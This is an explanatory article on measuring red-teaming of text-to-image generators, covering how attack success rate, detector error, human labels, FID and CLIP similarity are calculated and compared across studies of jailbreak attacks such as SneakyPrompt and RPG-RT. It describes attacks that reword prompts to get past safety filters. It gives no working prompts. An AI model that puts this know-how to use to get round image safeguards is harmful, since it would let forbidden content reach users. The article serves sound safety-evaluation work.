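# Using FID and CLIP similarity alongside attack success rate in red-teaming image generators

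## What red-teaming an image generator measures

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. People now make 4 billion images a week with one company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Developers forbid some kinds of picture, such as gore or sexual images, and add safety measures to prevent them. Red-teaming means testing those measures by trying to obtain the forbidden pictures. Red-teamers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce a forbidden picture, though they differ over what counts as an attempt and who judges the image.

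Research papers often report two other measures alongside ASR. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much two sets of images differ in the mean and spread of their features, the numbers an image-recognition network extracts from each picture. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. CLIP similarity is the cosine similarity of two images' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model called CLIP uses to represent what each picture shows. A higher value means the two pictures are more alike. Both measures need a second set of images for comparison, and where that set comes from depends on how the test is run.

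### From prompt to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers. The model then starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, with the encoded prompt steering each one. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, write the whole family as a single operation that the model repeats:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \mu(x, t, t_{\text{next}}, c)$$

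Here *x* is the unfinished picture, *c* is the prompt, and *t* runs down from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean image). The function μ is the update the model has learned. Some samplers also add a little randomness at each step. In many systems *x* is a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

Since the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture every time. A single image is weak evidence of what a prompt tends to produce, so testers usually generate several.

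Commercial products can be more complicated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a system with a "thinking mode" that reasons about the prompt and can search the web before generating an image, so the generator may work from more than what the user typed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of the GPT‑4o model itself. A tester outside the company sees only the prompt and the resulting picture or refusal.

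### Where safety measures act

A prompt filter scores each request before the model draws anything and blocks it if it looks forbidden. An image filter does the same with the finished picture. Developers can also change the generator so that it no longer draws a given kind of content, which researchers call concept erasure, or remove unwanted pictures from the training data. Inference-time guidance leaves the model as it is and pushes each denoising step away from the unwanted content.

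Researchers disagree about where guidance belongs. Zheng and colleagues group it with filters, because anyone who runs a model with public weights can switch off both. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) groups it with concept erasure, because both try to remove the content from the picture. The second grouping is more useful for measurement, because FID and CLIP similarity can be calculated only when there is a picture. The tester gets no picture when a filter works, but still gets one when guidance or concept erasure works, perhaps a tamer one or one that has lost the subject.

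Deployed products combine several safeguards. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks the request against policy. A separate monitoring model then examines all text and images going into the generator, as well as the output before the user sees it. OpenAI also filters its training data.

The target system is the generator under test together with any safety filters, and it is worth checking what a study included. *ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran its main experiments on three versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available generators, without concept erasure or safety filters, to see what the models would produce unaided. Its success rates of 56% to 63% are therefore not comparable with rates for a product that has all its filters on.

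### One test, in order

Cao and colleagues followed the usual sequence in their experiments, starting with original requests, which are prompts that ask for forbidden content. For the nudity category, they took 95 of these from I2P, a public collection of prompts for safety testing.

Cao and colleagues then gave each original request to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an undefended model, meaning one without safety measures. The pictures it produced are the reference images, which show what each request leads to when nothing blocks it. The researchers used five for each request, 475 in all.

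The attack then rewords the original request into an altered prompt meant to get past the safety measures. How it finds the rewording doesn't affect how the results are measured. Given the altered prompt, the target system either refuses or returns a picture. Cao and colleagues made 30 attempts per original request, with fresh noise each time, so one attack on one system could produce up to 2,850 images.

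A detector suited to the category then labels each image as a violation or as harmless. For nudity it was NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, and for trademarks it was a general object detector. Detectors make mistakes, so some images are miscounted in the ASR.

The last step is to calculate the scores. ASR uses the detector's labels and not the reference images, while FID and CLIP similarity use the reference images and not the labels. For CLIP similarity, Cao and colleagues compared each image with the five reference images for its own request and averaged the results. For FID, they pooled all the attack's images into one set and all the reference images into another, so FID doesn't depend on which image belongs to which request. They calculated both over every image the system returned, including the harmless ones, so when an attack has a low ASR, its FID may mostly reflect images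 that are not violations.

Some red-teaming has no original request. Li and colleagues looked for harmless-sounding prompts that an ordinary user might write but that led to harmful images. Such a test has no reference images in the sense used here. The researchers instead measured how varied the prompts were, reasoning that good test cases must be diverse to evaluate a model comprehensively.

### Blocked, harmless or violation

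In each attempt, the system blocks the request, returns an image that the detector labels harmless, or returns an image that the detector labels a violation. Cao and colleagues sort their results into these three outcomes, and OpenAI does much the same for its own product. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, 77.0% of attempts with one Images 2.5 model ended in a safe image, the safety system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in a violation that a user would have seen. These figures don't measure how often violations occur in ordinary use.

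The breakdown by category is more informative than the total:

| Category of prompt | Blocked | Safe image | Violation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.1% | 10.4% | 0.52% |
| Political | 9.2% | 90.4% | 0.35% |

The last column is nearly the same in both rows, but for very different reasons. With sexual prompts, the system relied almost entirely on blocking, which would leave a tester few images to examine. With political prompts, it nearly always produced an image. A "safe" label on one of those images could mean that the model drew an acceptable version of the scene, but it could equally mean that the image was unrelated to the prompt or incoherent.

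### Degenerate outputs

Degenerate outputs are images that are garbled, unrelated to the request or near copies of one another, so their labels are weak evidence about the target system. As a harmless example, suppose a company forbids its generator to draw bicycles, and a red-teamer's original request is for a postman leaning his bicycle against a bakery window in the rain.

- **Garbled:** the system returns grey smears with a few curved lines that might be spokes. The detector may or may not find a bicycle in it, and neither label means much.
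- **Off-target:** the system returns a sharp picture of a cycle race in the mountains. There is no postman and no bakery, but there are plenty of bicycles, and the detector correctly reports a violation.
- **Repeated:** the system returns a red bicycle against a white wall. It returns almost the same picture when the original request was for a school yard, and again when it was for a canal bridge. The detector counts a new violation each time.

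Degenerate outputs can raise or lower ASR. Off-target and repeated images raise it if they happen to contain the prohibited content. Garbled images tend to lower it because a detector often finds nothing in them, so a safety measure that only breaks the images can appear to have removed the content.

Suppose two red-teamers test this bicycle-free generator with the same 20 requests and generate five images per request. The numbers in the table are invented.

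| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images returned | 100 | 100 |
| Violations | 40 | 40 |
| ASR | 40% | 40% |
| Violations that show the requested scene | 34 | 2 |
| Clearly different pictures among the violations | 31 | 3 |
| Requests with at least one violation showing the requested scene | 14 | 1 |

Attack A gives the company 14 requests for which its safety measures failed, with pictures to study for each. Attack B gives it one such request, plus 38 near copies of the red bicycle against the white wall. If the company trained its image filter to recognise that one picture, Attack B's ASR would fall from 40% to 2%. The company might then think it had fixed the problem, even though Attack A would still work almost as well as before.

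Attacks with the same ASR can have different FIDs. Cao and colleagues ran several existing attacks against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in safety filter. P4D-K and SneakyPrompt both had an ASR of 14.39%, but FID was 60.15 for P4D-K and 90.01 for SneakyPrompt, so SneakyPrompt's images were, as a set, considerably further from the reference images. The reason can't be determined from FID alone. SneakyPrompt's images may have matched the requests less closely or repeated one another, or the filter may have let through fewer of them, which also affects FID.

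### The claim about FID and CLIP similarity

Cao and colleagues consider FID and CLIP similarity as important as ASR. They argue that poor values on both are a sign that the generator may be producing "low-quality and homogeneous images", and that the red-teamer has then not fully explored the system's vulnerabilities. They make this argument while explaining why they kept a component of their own attack that lowered its ASR.

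Cao and colleagues introduce FID and CLIP similarity as measures of how well an attack preserves the meaning of the original request, which is different from image quality or variety. An attack that produced sharp, varied pictures of the wrong scenes could also score badly on both. Poor scores are a reason to look at the images, because the scores alone don't show whether the images are garbled, off-target or repeated.

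The other inference uses the images to judge what the tester has learned. It is most convincing for repeated images, because 38 copies of one bicycle are close to a single finding. For off-target images, it depends on what the developer wants to know. If the generator must never draw a bicycle, the mountain race breaks that rule as clearly as the requested postman would have, and the missing bakery is irrelevant. If the developer is worried that users will get the particular forbidden picture they ask for, such as a faked photograph of a named person in a named place, an off-target violation is much weaker evidence that the safety measures have failed.

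## Attack success rate: what is counted and who decides

Studies calculate attack success rate differently. Some divide the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts, and others by the number of prompts. The number of successful attacks also depends on the detector that labels the images, and two detectors can give very different counts for the same images.

### Counting prompts and images

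Suppose a red-teamer has *N* altered prompts and tries each one *K* times. For try *j* with prompt *i*, let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the target system returns an image and 0 if it blocks the attempt. Let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if the system returns an image that the detector labels a violation, and 0 otherwise. Then:

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_{ij}$$

$$\text{ASR by image} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} v_{ij}$$

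$$\text{ASR by prompt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} v_{ij}$$

The maximum in the last formula is 1 if at least one of the *K* tries succeeded. The name "by image" is slightly imprecise because blocked attempts stay in the denominator even though they produce no image.

For example, a red-teamer might try 10 prompts, 30 times each, on the generator that must never draw a bicycle. The system blocks 60 of the 300 attempts and returns 240 images. The detector labels 30 of these images as violations, and they come from 8 of the 10 prompts. The bypass rate is 80%, ASR by image is 10% and ASR by prompt is 80%. Some testers might instead divide the violations by the images returned, which gives 12.5%.

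The bypass rate does not measure what the picture shows. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports it alongside ASR for an attack on DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI generator. The attack had a bypass rate of 95%, but its ASR was 63% with one set of detectors and 78% with another. The paper omits the bypass rate for concept erasure and guidance, which never block anything and so would always have a rate of 100%.

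ASR by prompt rises with the number of tries. If every try has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

ASR by prompt rises with the number of tries per prompt, even when the system is equally safe. If each try has a 1% chance of success, ASR by prompt is 1% with one try, 3% with three and 26% with 30.

Real prompts don't all have the same chance of succeeding. If one prompt in a hundred works every time and the others never do, ASR by image is again 1%, but ASR by prompt stays at 1% however many tries each prompt gets. Reporting both rates therefore shows whether the successes are spread over many prompts or come from a few.

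When a paper is unclear about its denominator, readers can sometimes infer it from the reported percentages. The 14.39% that Cao and colleagues report for two attacks is 410 out of 2,850 attempts. If the denominator were their 95 requests, the nearest possible values would be 13.68% and 14.74%, so their ASR evidently counts attempts.

Researchers can also make the numerator stricter. In *PC²* (2026), which is about politically sensitive pictures of public figures, an attempt succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

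$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{image produced} \wedge \text{meaning kept} \wedge \text{person recognisable}\right]$$

Five people judged the last two conditions after a pilot round on 40 other images. Under a rule like this, the image of the mountain cycle race with many bicycles but no postman would count as a failure. Studies that leave such a check out of attack success rate need a separate measure of whether the image matches the request.

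### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a request of a certain kind leads to a real violation under stated conditions. A comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each reported rate is a good estimate of its own probability (measurement validity). They give the analogy of a drug trial, in which nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

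The examples come from chatbots, whose responses, like the output of image generators, vary from one try to the next. One earlier study reported an attack success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack could use the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the established attack had only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

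Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without an attack. They gave 160 plain requests to the chatbot Llama 2 7B and took 50 responses to each, using a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 attacks on the same chatbot, with about 50 tries each, had reported 88% for the best attack and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a red-teamer who counts by prompt should show that an attack does better than repeating the plain request.

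In a related experiment, the researchers varied the randomness of the chatbot's responses. The average success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries climbed. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and over 49 tries those small chances produced successes.

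Comparisons of attacks on image generators can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' attack on DALL·E 3 needed about seven queries on average to find a prompt that worked, while five of the six rival attacks made no trial queries. The ASR, as judged by a classifier, was 63% for their attack and between 23% and 45% for those five, and some of that gap could come from the extra tries.

The choice of requests can make ASR an invalid measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the study of 17 attacks. They judged that, under OpenAI's policy at the time, answering would be a clear violation for one request, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. Some of the "adult content" requests in the same collection asked for things like tips on using dating apps. A high ASR on such requests is poor evidence that a system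 is unsafe. Comparing ASR across categories is also risky, because nobody has checked whether requests in different categories are equally hard to get past the safety measures.

### How detector errors change the rate

Even with well-chosen requests, a detector misses some real violations and flags some harmless images. Its recall is the share of real violations that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags.

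Suppose the system returns an image every time and a share α of the images are real violations. The detector catches recall × α of them. The other 1 − α are harmless, and it wrongly flags the false-positive rate times that share. The rate that the tester sees is, on average, the sum of the two:

$$\text{observed ASR} = \text{recall}\times\alpha + \text{false-positive rate}\times(1-\alpha)$$

For example, suppose the true ASR is 1%, and the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 2,000 images, 20 are real violations and the detector catches 16. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 harmless images. The tester counts 115 violations and reports an ASR of 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate. The detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 16 out of 115, or 14%.

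With the same detector, a generator that never produced a violation would still have a measured ASR of 5%. A true rate of 20% would be measured correctly, and a true rate of 50% would be measured as 42.5%. A detector can therefore be adequate for testing weakly protected models but useless for testing a commercial product where violations are rare.

Counting by prompt makes false positives more damaging. If a safe generator gets 30 tries per prompt and the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, 79% of prompts will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The figure is lower if the errors cluster on a few prompts.

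A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed ASR}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

At low rates, the estimated true rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate in the example were 4% instead of 5%, the observed 5.75% would imply a true rate of 2.3% instead of 1%.

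The errors can also differ between the systems a tester wants to compare, even when overall accuracy is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time, and a detector that is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The detector gives the first system an average ASR of 46% and the second 60%. Those figures imply recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

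The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on two of Anthropic's chatbots. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Image detectors also give different results, partly because they detect different things. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports success rates from three classifiers for prompts about bias. NudeNet, which detects nudity rather than bias, gave 31%. Q16, which covers a wider range of inappropriate content including hate and bias, gave 6%, and a third classifier, SD NSFW, gave 41%.

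*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) scored one attack against six safety measures with two detectors, NudeNet and Falconsai. With both detectors, the attack did worst against the two measures that act inside the generator, and the paper treats the results as consistent. But the ranking of two other measures depends on the detector. With NudeNet, the ASR was 100% against one image filter and 80% against a prompt filter, which makes the prompt filter look much stronger. With Falconsai, the ASRs were 84% and 86%, which makes the prompt filter look slightly weaker.

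### Detectors against human labels

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of image detectors with human labellers. The researchers, who work at the AI security company White Circle, were testing commercial generators whose safety measures let few violations through. People labelled about 1,300 images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only the explicit ones counted as violations.

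Kharlapenko and colleagues then measured how well several detectors matched those labels. Their preferred detector is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, which scores each image from 0 to 1 against a written definition of the violation. They call it calibrated because they revised the definitions after looking at false positives in pilot runs, and chose the threshold by comparison with human labels. For nudity, the results were as follows, with precision first and recall second:

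| Target system | Violations among labelled images | Calibrated Gemini | InternVL2 | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | 67% / 70% | 35% / 79% | 67% / 8% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 22 of 87 | 56% / 91% | 29% / 95% | 17% / 5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 21 of 64 | 68% / 71% | 33% / 95% | 71% / 24% |
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 | 87% / 76% | 70% / 83% | 88% / 55% |

On DALL·E 3 images, NudeNet was usually right when it flagged an image, but it missed more than 90% of violations. InternVL2, an open vision-language model, caught most of the violations, but about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. An ASR calculated with NudeNet would therefore tend to be too low on these images, while one calculated with InternVL2 would tend to be too high.

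NudeNet's recall also ranged from 5% on Nano Banana 2 to 55% on Leonardo.ai. If two systems produced violations equally often but NudeNet's recall differed this much between them, a tester relying on it would wrongly conclude that one was far safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this problem, and here it arises with real detectors and generators.

The comparison somewhat favours Gemini. Kharlapenko and colleagues sorted the images in the main nudity set by their Gemini score and included extra high-scoring ones. This under-represents images that Gemini scored too low, so its recall looks better than it would on a random sample. They also gave Gemini definitions written for this purpose, while they ran the older detectors at thresholds taken from earlier papers.

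A study that names its detector but not the threshold leaves out much of what determines its ASR. On a slightly different set of 177 DALL·E 3 images, Gemini had a precision of 59% and a recall of 77% at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.8, precision rose to 100% but recall fell to 9%, about as low as NudeNet's.

Some detectors won't label every image. GPT-4.1 refused to label 242 of 582 images with sexual content, and Kharlapenko and colleagues excluded the model. A tester who counted each refusal as "harmless" would lower the ASR without learning anything about the images.

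The detectors did worse on content other than nudity. On 433 DALL·E 3 images about hate, self-injury, suicide and graphic violence, calibrated Gemini had a precision of 49% and a recall of 69%, so about half its flags were wrong. InternVL2 had a precision of 25% and a recall of 62%. People also disagreed more about these images, since it isn't always obvious whether a red liquid is meant to be blood. Some of the apparent detector error may therefore be uncertainty about the correct label.

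### Rescoring earlier attacks

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three earlier attack methods with the detectors those methods normally use, then scored the same images with calibrated Gemini. They ran RPG-RT, the attack by Cao and colleagues, on DALL·E 3, and the other two on a generator of their own.

| Attack method | Success by its usual detector | Success by calibrated Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 100% | 0% |
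| FGPI-style | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (7%) |
| RPG-RT | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

The RPG-RT row changes the denominator from prompts to images as well as changing the detector, which makes the fall from 52% to 0.3% look much larger than it is. Each of the 33 prompts had about 30 tries, for 990 in total. The three images counted in the calibrated ASR came from at most three prompts, so that ASR is at most 9% by prompt. NudeNet's 17 successful prompts required at least 17 flagged images, so its ASR by image was at least 1.7%. On either scale, the number of successes fell by a factor of at least 5.7, which is still a large drop.

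NudeNet missed nearly all the violations in the human-labelled DALL·E 3 images, yet it found several times as many in RPG-RT's images as calibrated Gemini did. This is probably because RPG-RT adjusts its prompts according to the detector's labels. If NudeNet wrongly flags some harmless images, the attack is rewarded for producing more of them. A detector's error rates on one set of images may therefore poorly predict its errors on images from an attack that trained against it. Testers can reduce this problem by scoring the results with a detector that the attack never used.

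When Kharlapenko and colleagues trained RPG-RT with calibrated Gemini instead, its ASR by image on DALL·E 3 rose from 0.3% to 1.7%. That is still far below the 31.33% that Cao and colleagues had reported, but the tests differed in more than the detector. Cao and colleagues used ten hand-picked prompts that they didn't publish, so Kharlapenko and colleagues substituted 33 others from the published material. OpenAI may also have strengthened its filters between the tests.

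The detector explains none of the fall for three other attacks, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran them on open models, they had ASRs of 92% to 100%, close to the published figures. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0% both by their usual detectors and by human review.

### Human-verified rates

Kharlapenko and colleagues also developed an attack of their own and had people check the images that calibrated Gemini flagged. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of three tries produced a violation. These are the nudity results from the final stage of testing, with about 1,500 attempts per system:

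| Target system | ASR by calibrated Gemini | Human-verified ASR |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% |

Human reviewers rejected between 35% and 45% of the attack successes Gemini had flagged, even though Gemini had matched human labels for nudity better overall than NudeNet or InternVL2. The success rates after review could be too low, because the reviewers saw only what Gemini had flagged and couldn't add violations it had missed.

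The three tries per prompt matter when comparing these figures with others. If every prompt had the same chance of success, 13.33% in three tries would correspond to 4.7% per attempt and 76% in 30 tries. The 13.33% figure would therefore look misleadingly high beside another study's ASR by image, and misleadingly low beside its ASR for 30 tries.

For the categories other than nudity, there were usually too many flagged images to check them all. Kharlapenko and colleagues instead multiplied the detector's ASR by its precision on a labelled sample, which removes the expected false positives but doesn't add back missed violations. On Nano Banana 2, self-injury and graphic violence looked about equally easy to attack before the adjustment, with ASRs of 50.5% and 54.9%. Gemini's precision was 93% for self-injury but only 38% for graphic violence, so the adjusted ASRs were 47.0% and 20.9%.

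The human labels have weaknesses too. The labellers belonged to the team that built the attack and wrote the paper, and they received little guidance on what counted as a violation. They agreed moderately on nudity, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 to 0.57, but much less on hate, with a kappa of 0.24. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Borderline images didn't count as violations, so a company with a broader ban would find more of them, and some of the "false positives" of NudeNet and InternVL2 would become correct.

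Kharlapenko and colleagues call their versions of the earlier attacks "best effort". They had no code for FGPI and rebuilt it from the published description. They used the published code for RPG-RT and got an ASR of 75% on an open model where RPG-RT's developers had reported 77%, so that reproduction at least seems sound. Their evidence that detectors can badly misstate ASR is strong because it doesn't depend on how faithfully they reproduced each attack, but their near-zero rates for particular attacks are less certain.

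### Where detectors and people agree

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement in *Reading Between the Pixels*. They used GPT-4o as the detector and asked three volunteers who had no part in designing the attack to judge a random subset of the images. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the volunteers on 92.5% of the subset, with a kappa of 0.85.

The task was probably easier, though, because the violations were harmful text inside the pictures, such as instructions on a whiteboard. GPT-4o copied out the text, then decided whether it was harmful and whether it answered the original request. It didn't have to judge how much nudity or blood a picture contained.

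Violations were also common. A kappa of 0.85 with 92.5% agreement implies 50% agreement by chance, as expected when about half the images are violations. The attack's average ASR was about 66%, and mislabelling a few per cent of images makes little difference at that level. If only 1% of the images were violations, a detector that wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones would produce an ASR of more than 7%. Good agreement in this study is therefore compatible with the poor precision that Kharlapenko and colleagues found on systems that rarely fail.

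High agreement can also hide errors that all go the same way. *Reading Scene States* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with three people on 50 text responses to harmful requests. The model agreed with the majority on 46 of them (92%), but it counted 36 successes (an ASR of 72%) where the people counted 40 (80%). The four disagreements must therefore all have been successes that the model missed.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of judging from the images whether an attack had succeeded. One used classifiers, NudeNet for sexual content and Q16 for violent, disturbing and illegal content, and the other used the vision-language model InternVL2. They tested seven attacks against six safety measures that act inside the generator. InternVL2 gave a higher ASR than the classifiers in all 42 combinations, by between 2 and 18 percentage points. Against one of these measures, the classifiers gave an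 attack called RAB 70% and Zhang and colleagues' own attack 69%, while InternVL2 gave them 88% and 74%.

Zhang and colleagues report both rates because they think classifiers often fail to recognise violations in complex images. To check InternVL2, they ran sensitive prompts through generators with the filters off. InternVL2 flagged a violation for about 90% of the prompts, while an existing classifier, different from the two in the main results, flagged one for about 25%. But they assumed that every prompt should produce a violation and included no harmless images, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

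The extra violations could therefore be real ones that the classifier missed, or false positives. Both are plausible because, measured against the labels from Kharlapenko and colleagues, InternVL2 had higher recall than NudeNet for nudity on DALL·E 3 but much lower precision. However, the two studies used InternVL2 differently. Zhang and colleagues asked it three questions about each image and required two positive answers, so its error rates in one study may not apply to the other.

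The two groups also disagree about SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3. Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 40% by classifier and 55% by InternVL2, while Kharlapenko and colleagues report 0% by both NudeNet and human review. Zhang and colleagues used only 40 prompts. Ten were about sexual content, the only category in Kharlapenko and colleagues' test, and the other 30 were scored with Q16. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried Q16 on DALL·E 3 images of graphic violence, it caught every real violation, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Differences in category, detector or test date could each account for much of the gap. Human labels for Zhang and colleagues' images would show how much of it comes from the detector.

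## Fréchet Inception Distance: how it is calculated and what moves it

Unlike attack success rate, FID doesn't depend on a detector's labels. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. FID uses both the generated images and the real ones they are meant to resemble, whereas the Inception Score, an older measure, uses only the generated images.

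### From images to one number

The first step is to pass each image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. FID uses the 2,048 numbers from the network's last pooling layer, just before the classification layer, as the image's features.

The second step summarises each set of images by a mean and a covariance matrix. The mean is a list of 2,048 averages, one per feature. The covariance matrix is 2,048 by 2,048, with about 2.1 million distinct values. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how each pair of features varies together.

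The third step compares the two summaries:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_a-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_a\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

- $\mu_a$ and $\mu_r$ are the means of the attack's images and the reference images.
- $\lVert \mu_a-\mu_r\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between them: subtract one mean from the other feature by feature, square the differences and add them up.
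- $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the two covariance matrices.
- $(\Sigma_a\Sigma_r)^{1/2}$ is a matrix square root, meaning the matrix that gives $\Sigma_a\Sigma_r$ when multiplied by itself.
- $\operatorname{Tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The first term grows as the average image shifts, and the second grows as the spread changes. If each set were a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, FID would be the smallest average squared distance the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. FID is 0 when the means and covariances match, and it has no upper limit.

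Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance for practical reasons, although a complete description of a distribution can require far more. They assumed a Gaussian because, of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, it adds the least further information.

The paper that introduced FID tested it on photographs of celebrities' faces damaged with random noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or black and white specks. It also tested sets in which ImageNet pictures replaced some of the faces. In all six tests, FID rose steadily as the damage or the share of ImageNet pictures increased. Swirled faces are somewhat like garbled outputs, and ImageNet pictures among faces are somewhat like off-target ones, so both faults can raise FID.

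### Three faults with the same score

With only one feature, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_a-\mu_r)^2 + (\sigma_a-\sigma_r)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation, or spread. Suppose the reference images have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and three attacks produce these sets:

| Attack's images | Mean | Spread | Calculation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 1 | 1 | 1² + 0² | 1 |
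| Identical | 0 | 0 | 0² + (−1)² | 1 |
| Over-scattered | 0 | 2 | 0² + 1² | 1 |

In the bicycle test, the drifted set might be mountain cycle races, the identical set might be one red bicycle repeated 100 times, and the over-scattered set might be unrelated scenes of every kind. FID is 1 for all three, so the score alone is not enough to identify the fault. Faults can also combine, as in a set with a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2, which also has an FID of 1.

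A tester can recover some of the lost information by reporting the two terms separately, along with the total variance of each set, $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_a)$ and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$. In the example, only the drifted set has a non-zero first term, and the variances of 0 and 4 distinguish the other two sets. These cases are harder to separate with real images, because copies of one picture will usually also have a different mean from a varied reference set.

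Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, found the same ambiguity with features from real photographs. Chen took two sets of 2,500 images and shrank or stretched one set's features around their mean. Shrinking them by 20% gave almost the same FID as stretching them by 10%. Shrinking them by 10% gave an FID of 19.43, slightly better than the 19.50 for the untouched set, so a mild loss of variety looked like an improvement. (The untouched set doesn't score 0 because samples of this size still differ by chance.)

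Chen also compared image sets with mild and severe losses of variety, using 200 images per set. FID was higher for the severe loss in only 27 of 100 pairs, which is worse than guessing. A low FID in a small red-teaming study is therefore poor evidence that the images are varied.

### When the reference images come from another generator

Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with the real photographs in the training data. A low FID meant that the generator's pictures, as a set, resembled real ones. Cao and colleagues instead use reference images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their FID measures closeness to that model's output, including its style and mistakes. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 tended to draw bicycles with bent wheels, drawing the wheels correctly would worsen a target system's FID.

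A newer generator can therefore score worse just because its pictures look different. Cao and colleagues ran their attack, RPG-RT, on Stable Diffusion 3 and on SLD-strong, an early Stable Diffusion model with inference-time guidance. ASR was 97.26% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 76.95% on SLD-strong, but FID was much worse on Stable Diffusion 3. The other attacks they tried on both systems show smaller gaps:

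| Attack | FID on SLD-strong | FID on Stable Diffusion 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-RT | 58.58 | 87.78 | +29.20 |
| FLIRT | 81.13 | 92.70 | +11.57 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 63.78 | 72.54 | +8.76 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 84.29 | 89.59 | +5.30 |
| SneakyPrompt | 91.22 | 90.67 | −0.55 |

Style plausibly explains part of the difference. SLD-strong's images should keep much of the look of early Stable Diffusion, while Stable Diffusion 3 is a different model with different training. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was released between early Stable Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 3, and RPG-RT's FID on it, 73.71, also falls between the other two scores.

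But the content of the images must matter too, because style alone should add a similar amount to every attack's FID. For example, only 20.60% of SneakyPrompt's attempts on SLD-strong succeeded, so most of its images there were probably tamer than the reference images. That would have raised its FID and narrowed the gap.

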